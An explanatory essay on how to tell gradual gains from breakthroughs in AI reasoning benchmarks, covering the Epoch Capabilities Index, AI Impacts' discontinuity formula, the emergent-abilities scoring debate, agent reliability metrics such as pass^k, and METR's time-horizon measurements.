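# Measuring progress in AI reasoning: how to tell gradual gains from breakthroughs

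## What would count as a breakthrough

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly by giving successive models the same tests and comparing their scores. Tests of reasoning use problems whose steps depend on one another, such as writing a proof, doing a long calculation, or fixing a large program. When a new model scores far above all earlier ones, it may have an ability they lacked. But the score may also roughly fit the existing trend, or the jump may come mostly from a change in the test. The score alone may not show which explanation is right.

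Results from 2025 and 2026 show that scores on one test can jump while a broader measure rises steadily, which makes it hard to tell whether a breakthrough has occurred. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many tests. The best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, at what Epoch AI estimates is 14 points a year. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a gain of 7.4 points compared with the 7.0 expected from the trend. Over much the same months, scores rose sharply on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the same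 company's Fable 5 then reached 88%.

### What a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI says it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this reason. The ECI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data site Globaia points out that only the difference between two models' scores is therefore meaningful.

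Most of these models are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both from September 2024, as the first. Much of their training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by comparing a number or running tests on code.

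A score also depends on things outside the model. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which provides its tools, memory and rules for retrying. The computing budget is how much computation the model may use on each task, which evaluators control through effort settings, limits on output length or the number of attempts. Both can change a score considerably. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that works longer on each question, scored 161.7. OpenAI released the two on the same day, yet the gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Models with the same score can also differ in cost, which a chart of scores doesn't show. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on the company's index at about 40% of the cost per task.

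### Four explanations for a large rise

Suppose the best score on an open-ended scale rises by 2 points every quarter and reaches 16 after a year. The table shows four ways the series could continue.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
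| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 46 | 56 |
| Artefact, as reported | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Artefact, on a fresh test | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Steady accumulation never produces a big step here, but a company that compares its Q8 model with its Q1 model can still report that the score more than doubled. Steady growth in ability can also produce a real jump in a percentage score. If most problems in a set are about equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them fails nearly all of them, and a slightly stronger model solves most. This may partly explain the FrontierMath scores. Those scores also come from a single company that was catching up. Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, while the record, which other companies held when Opus 4.5 came out, rose by 9.4 points between the two releases.

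A level shift is a jump above the earlier trend, after which progress may continue at the old pace. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. Epoch AI has reported a slope change on the ECI, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

An artefact is a rise in score that comes from the measurement. One common cause is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Another is how evaluators handle refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer test questions sent through Anthropic's programming interface when one of its protective filters flagged them. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators then had to choose between scoring the refusal as a failure and passing the question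 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the same model could get two different scores. A similar problem affects a comparison that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Astra's score on a professional-work benchmark covered all 122 tasks, while its rival's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The dropped tasks were 7% of the benchmark, and OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points.

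In the invented series, a level shift, a slope change and an artefact all give a score of 26 in Q5, when people are arguing about the new result. Waiting two quarters separates the slope change from the level shift, but it doesn't expose the artefact, since every later model may have the same inflated score. Somebody has to run a fresh test to expose it.

"Breakthrough" needs a fairly strict definition: a jump in ability, or a change in its rate of improvement, that persists when evaluators vary the test, the scale and the computing budget. A gain that doesn't appear on new tests of the same ability is specific to the benchmark.

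### Counting a jump in years

How large does a jump have to be? AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, faced this question when it searched the history of technology for sudden progress, and it needed a unit that would work for ships, explosives and chess programs alike. Its answer, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, is to state a jump as years of progress at the earlier rate:

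discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is above 10 years and large if it is above 100. When a trend grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

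The result depends almost entirely on the earlier rate. Had the quantity been growing by 20 units a year, the same step to 800 would be 10 years of progress in 5, and the survey would not have recorded that 5-year lead. AI Impacts chose the rate by judgement, within some conventions. It assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly showed something else, favoured the exponential in doubtful cases, and took the average rate between the first and last points of whatever period seemed relevant. It kept the old trend after a single jump and started a new, faster one after two in a row. It did not judge points with fewer than two earlier points, or points whose predecessors were probably missing from the record. Because many trends were too irregular to extrapolate confidently, a researcher also decided whether each jump departed clearly from an established trend, and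 AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. It found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large, from 63 events. Only 14 of the large ones were also robust, and those came from ten events. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. These counts overstate how common discontinuities are in technology generally, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. They call the figures a loose upper bound at best. The two AI trends had no substantial discontinuities. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was not ten years ahead of the trend in error rate, though the competition had only two years of earlier data. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 was ten years ahead of its trend either.

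The choice of metric alone could determine whether an advance counted as a breakthrough. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of product performance, which are closer to the purpose of the work, such as cotton cleaned per person per day. Features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend and performance measures averaged 0.3. The second group had only six trends, so the contrast is suggestive at most. But it fits the puzzle from 2026 if one thinks of a single benchmark as something like a feature and a broad index as somewhat closer to overall performance.

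The assumed shape of the earlier trend mattered just as much. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects the hyperbolic curve that also fits the data. Land speed records show none against a single straight line through all the records, but four if one splits the history into several lines. With the single line, the measure misses even a large change in the rate of progress. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164.

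The formula gives a similar result for the first reasoning models. On Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set twelve weeks before. Epoch AI puts the pace of non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, which makes o1-mini about ten months early. But that estimate is based partly on models released after o1-mini. If we use only the records up to then and average between the first and last points, as AI Impacts does, the earlier pace was 3 points a year and o1-mini was about two years early. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about o1-mini's score, the lead could also have been as little as three months at the 6-point pace. A ten-year lead was impossible, because it would take 60 points at that pace and the whole climb from GPT-4 to Fable 5 is 36. Yet the pace of the record more than doubled. Measuring a lead in time is therefore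 still useful for AI, but the thresholds have to be in months, and a change of pace needs a separate test.

### What to settle before the data arrive

Someone who chooses the metric, trend and threshold after seeing a score can reach almost any verdict, so an indicator is useful only if all three are fixed beforehand.

Defining a breakthrough starts with choosing what to measure, because different measures rank the same models differently. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version. Performance on actual work may be different again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none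 met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index.

The baseline has to specify the models and dates that define the earlier trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the ECI by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but one of similar size in late 2025. The date of the change therefore depends on whether the baseline is the industry record, which gives 2024, or Anthropic's models alone, which give late 2025. A fair comparison also takes the old and new scores from the same edition of the data, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. The statistical method has changed too, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

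Epoch AI's trend page offers a decent example of how to set the threshold. Using data from 1 September 2026, it publishes a range for each future date that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. For 19 November 2026, two days after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, the trend value is 168.3 and the range is 164.7 to 174.4. A record above 174.4 would be only mildly surprising. If each record has a 5% chance of landing above the range, and records are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one in thirteen will do so, and thirteen is the number of reasoning-model records behind the trend. Requiring two such records in a row would be safer.

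A reported score should come with the harness and a numerical budget, such as a cost per task or a cap on output. Otherwise a developer can raise the score by using more computation, and a real gain in efficiency can look like no progress.

The last item is the result that would count against a breakthrough. People leave this out most often, probably because it is unwelcome. For a claimed slope change on the ECI, that result could be the next two records falling back inside the old range. For a claimed new ability in mathematics, it could be the gain disappearing on problems written after the model's training ended, or when the new model is limited to its predecessor's budget.

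## How the choice of score can create or hide a jump

The scoring rule in the metric that evaluators fix in advance can by itself create or hide a jump. Researchers worked this out in a debate over "emergent abilities" that began in 2022 and continues today.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

As language models get larger, their text prediction generally improves along a smooth curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks that didn't follow this curve. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and it measured size by a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and by the amount of computation used in training. On eight tasks, models did about as well as guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did far better.

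On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, where scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. If these jumps were real, researchers couldn't use tests on small models to predict what a large one could do.

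Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part in the jumps, because a rule that accepts only a perfect answer could hide small improvements until they added up. So they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. On six tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores hadn't moved. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since several of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers where errors can accumulate. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

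### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p. Each further step multiplies the chance by p again, so:

chance of completing the task = p^n

If a 20-step task counts as solved only when every step is correct, and errors are independent, a per-step accuracy of 90% gives a score of 12%, 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. Giving credit for each correct step would produce scores of 90%, 95% and 99% for the same work. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the effect of a small improvement also depends on the starting accuracy. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds a third of a percentage point to the score, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15 points.

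Real mistakes are rarely independent, and they often cluster on hard problems. A model that gets every step right on nine problems in ten and every step wrong on the tenth also has a p of 0.90, yet it solves 90% of the problems. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the shape of a curve than for forecasting a score.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, based their argument on this formula, with each token as a step. Tokens are the small pieces of text, such as digits, that a model produces one at a time. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by counting how many tokens had to be added, deleted or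 replaced to correct each one. This count grows roughly in line with the number of wrong tokens, and by this measure performance improved steadily with size. With larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to solve the problems got a few right, more than chance would give.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled there appeared under just two scoring rules: exact matching, and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the option the model rates most probable is correct and none otherwise. This is limited evidence that the rules create jumps, because they would account for most jumps anyway if most tasks used them. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer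 and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers scored the same networks by the share of images rebuilt with an error below a suitable cutoff, scores stayed near zero for small networks and rose sharply for larger ones. They got a similar jump from a model that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when it got every character in a short sequence right.

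These experiments show that a scoring rule can be enough to create a jump. They don't show that it created every reported jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allowed that language models might have emergent abilities. They also pointed out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look emergent by chance. (They put the number at about a million, though their own figures multiply out to 88,000.)

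### Jumps that survive a smoother score

One reply is that people often care about the threshold itself. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a related argument that crossing a relevant baseline is a practically significant jump even on a continuous score. This seems largely right. A model that completes 82% of 20-step tasks may be worth using where one that completes 12% isn't, even if p rose gradually. But where such a jump appears depends on the number of steps evaluators choose, so it is a breakthrough in usefulness for some tasks and not, in the strict sense, a breakthrough in ability.

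Other researchers report jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots task performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It covers three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each saved at different points in training. On three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 list, the curve turned upwards at a visible tipping point, and the researchers concluded that continuous metrics could not eliminate it.

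It is more revealing to repeat the training with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its data. Most studies of scale use a single run for each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used 200 seeds at each size to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs had learned to handle the longer sums and others had mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Somebody who trained one model at each size could therefore have seen a jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the seeds.

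Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained, so the scoring rule can't explain the split. They did find one sudden change with size, which was that successful runs first appeared when the models reached a certain minimum depth or width, well before most runs succeeded.

To test something closer to a real language model, they erased part of the final layers of Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The runs of the half-billion-parameter model split again, with one group scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or higher. Retraining this way takes less compute than training from scratch but only approximates it. Much of the split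 also came from whether a model had relearned how to give a valid answer, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internals of models at the moment of the jump. They used Pythia, a set of open models, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The saved versions were mostly 1,000 steps apart, in runs of 143,000 steps. The timing of the jump varied with the seed. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

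The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the leap, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real internal change, but it occurred during the training of one small model and was measured mainly on single prompts, whereas the 2022 claims were about finished models of different sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures during training, but those measures describe the model's vocabulary and word lengths, which are even further from reasoning.

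If large models behave similarly, luck could partly determine whether a developer's single training run produces a narrow skill. Luck should have much less effect on scores that average over many skills, which is another reason to expect a single benchmark to move more erratically than a broad index.

### Smooth afterwards, hard to predict beforehand

Results from finished models can fall on a smooth curve that nobody could have predicted in advance. The three researchers behind the 2023 paper later studied this problem with others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely results on each question tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first measure was the probability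 a model assigned to the right answer out of everything it could have written. Its correlation with computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the measure counted only the probabilities of the options on offer. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but plain accuracy weakened the link further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong one's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model now gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer more probability. A forecaster has to predict both changes. In 2023, the Brier score smoothed LaMDA's jumps, but it did not make results on individual questions predictable.

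Whole benchmarks aren't reliably predictable either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. The pattern could also depend on the setup, as three of the ten tasks shared by two studies showed a different trend in each. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might fix some of this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describe careful metrics as only a partial remedy, but they rely on several of the same studies, so they aren't really independent confirmation.

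A jump in the score may be easier to foresee by looking inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that attends to the previous token, which is known to help models continue repeated patterns. Models that formed this component earlier almost always acquired that ability earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. However, in a setting where the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. A rule that also checked other parts of the mechanism gave none. This is a single author's result on small models, and the method works only if researchers already know the mechanism, which they usually don't for abilities such as proving theorems.

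*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claimed jump by using a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the jump. If the jump still appears after these checks, it is much less likely to be caused by the scoring.

### Why acceleration needs equal steps

Even a smooth score may not show how fast models are improving. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores usually rank models reasonably well, but a rise from 20% to 30% may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%. That depends on which questions the test's designers happened to include.

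Three hypothetical models, released six months apart, have a 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 chance of getting a step right. The table applies the p^n formula to tasks of different lengths.

| Test | First model | Second model | Third model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 90% | 95% | 99% | 5 points | 4 points |
| 5-step tasks | 59% | 77% | 95% | 18 points | 18 points |
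| 20-step tasks | 12% | 36% | 82% | 24 points | 46 points |

Progress slows slightly on the first test, holds steady on the second and nearly doubles its pace on the third. The models are the same in every row, and all three tests rank them in the same order. Claiming acceleration means comparing the sizes of two gains, which requires an interval scale. Telling a level shift from a slope change requires one too. AI Impacts converts a jump into years of progress by dividing it by the earlier rate, so its method has the same problem. This conversion would put the third model more than five months ahead of the trend on 20-step tasks, but about a month behind on single steps.

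Broader measures don't automatically solve this. Critics dispute whether a point on the ECI represents the same amount of ability throughout the scale, and an extra hour of time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate) doesn't necessarily represent a fixed amount of ability either. More modest claims hold up better. If the share of completed 20-step tasks is what matters, one can say that it is accelerating without extending the claim to reasoning in general. One can also check whether the acceleration appears under several plausible scales. Some comparisons need only rankings and dates, such as how many months pass before another company's model matches a record.

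### Floors and ceilings

Every percentage score is bounded at both ends. Near the bottom, a floor effect hides differences between weak models. A model with a p of 0.80 should complete about 1% of 20-step tasks, so on a test of 50 such tasks it will more often than not score zero, the same as a model that can't do any of the steps. On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing.

Chance-level scores have misled researchers before. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design or training method might be to blame. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

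Near the top of a test's scale, a ceiling effect hides differences between strong models. Cutting the error rate on single steps from 1% to 0.1% raises the score on a test of single steps by less than a point. On a task of 1,000 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from almost zero to 37%. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the ceiling below 100%, and the last few points may then measure agreement with those mistakes.

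Steady progress can look like a burst followed by a slowdown as scores move from the floor to the ceiling. If the odds of getting a step right start at 4 to 1 and double with every release, scores on 20-step tasks will run 1%, 9%, 30%, 54%, 73%, 86% and 92%. The gains grow until the fourth release and then shrink. The FrontierMath scores crossed nearly all of this sensitive middle range, so they aren't enough on their own to show that progress in mathematics sped up. Evaluators can reduce the problem by including tasks of many lengths and difficulties, so that old and new models both score well away from the floor and ceiling.

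## Multi-step reliability: repeated runs and longer tasks

Tests with tasks of many lengths show how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Reliability also includes whether a model that has solved a task once will solve it again. An average score can hide a change in either.

### Running the same task again

Language models often behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task and then decide how to combine the results. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick one correct attempt out of many failures. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it suits work such as handling refunds, where each customer gets only one attempt. If a model solves a task with probability p and the runs are independent:

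pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators calculate these for each task and average over all tasks. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary average score. With eight attempts, they can differ greatly, as the example of two invented models shows.

| | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves half the tasks every time and the rest never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

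Users of the first model could learn which tasks to give it. The second model solves nearly every task within eight tries, but it is almost useless unless users can check its answers.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for a test of customer-service agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools. Here, the tools let it read and change the records of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the one state that the company's rules and the customer's wishes allow, and its messages must contain the information the customer needed. Both models word their messages differently on each run, so the conversation varies while the task stays the same.

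Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from a set of runs by counting the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded and dividing by the total number of groups of k. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 4, the estimate is 70 ÷ 210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fourth power gives 41%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task on every run, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it always solved the same 61% of tasks, pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual result lies between these, which means GPT-4o solved some tasks consistently but was erratic on others.

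An agent can pass a τ-bench task by reaching the right final state, even if it never asks for a confirmation that the rules require. The answer key also had mistakes, and a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If the key is wrong, a capable agent may fail the task on every run and appear unable to do it.

Eight runs are also too few to support strong claims. Even eight successes out of eight support a claim of only about 69% reliability at 95% confidence. A model with a true success rate of 99% gets through n runs without a failure with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Claiming at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs. A claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Running one task 300 times gives evidence about that task, while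 running 300 randomly chosen tasks once each gives evidence about average reliability on that kind of work.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the broadest attempt to answer this. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. These were the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the error check, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was.

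They computed twelve metrics from the results, grouped as consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which particular tasks they would fail. Most handled broken tools well, but several still did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

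The overall score probably makes progress look somewhat slower than it was. Resistance to tool faults and to format changes was already close to its maximum for most models, and these two metrics make up two-ninths of the score. The consistency metric can also fall when a model improves. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an older model fails a hard task five times out of five and a newer one solves it three times out of five, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

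Reliability needs a separate measure because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as the two invented models do. The Princeton group accepts that a model that never errs would be an exception. Their results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency, but weaker evidence of how far reliability lags, because the accuracy and reliability scores have different scales and the study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

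### Measuring task length in human time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures how AI models perform as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper used tasks from HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (research engineering), plus 66 new, shorter tasks. The 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks.

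METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing and uses an estimate. It then runs each model on each task, about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and six times now. Finally it fits a curve for each model:

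P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and α sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. With natural logarithms and α = 0.77, the model has an 80% chance of success on a task one-sixth as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on a task six times as long. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

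METR (2026) warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unsupervised for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show which of the two invented models an agent resembles. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to a GPT-5 agent's horizon (90 minutes to three hours), the agent succeeded on every run for about a third of tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent may have succeeded on every run of some tasks just by luck, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a better than even chance of succeeding on six runs in a row.

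The table gives the horizons in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 0.10 |
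| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 0.18 |

The size of a measured gain can depend on the success rate chosen. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled in about three months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold doesn't measure dependable performance. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at similar rates too. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

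### Where the horizon stops working

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows little more than that the model is near the top of the scale. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR (2026) had measured human times for just five. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

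The levels also depend on METR's task suite and curve fitting. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A jump between two published values may therefore come from a change in the suite or the fit rather than from the model.

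The human timings are another source of error, since METR treats each one as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these timings through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate thus seems more reliable than the horizons themselves, although ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger professionals on harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate too.

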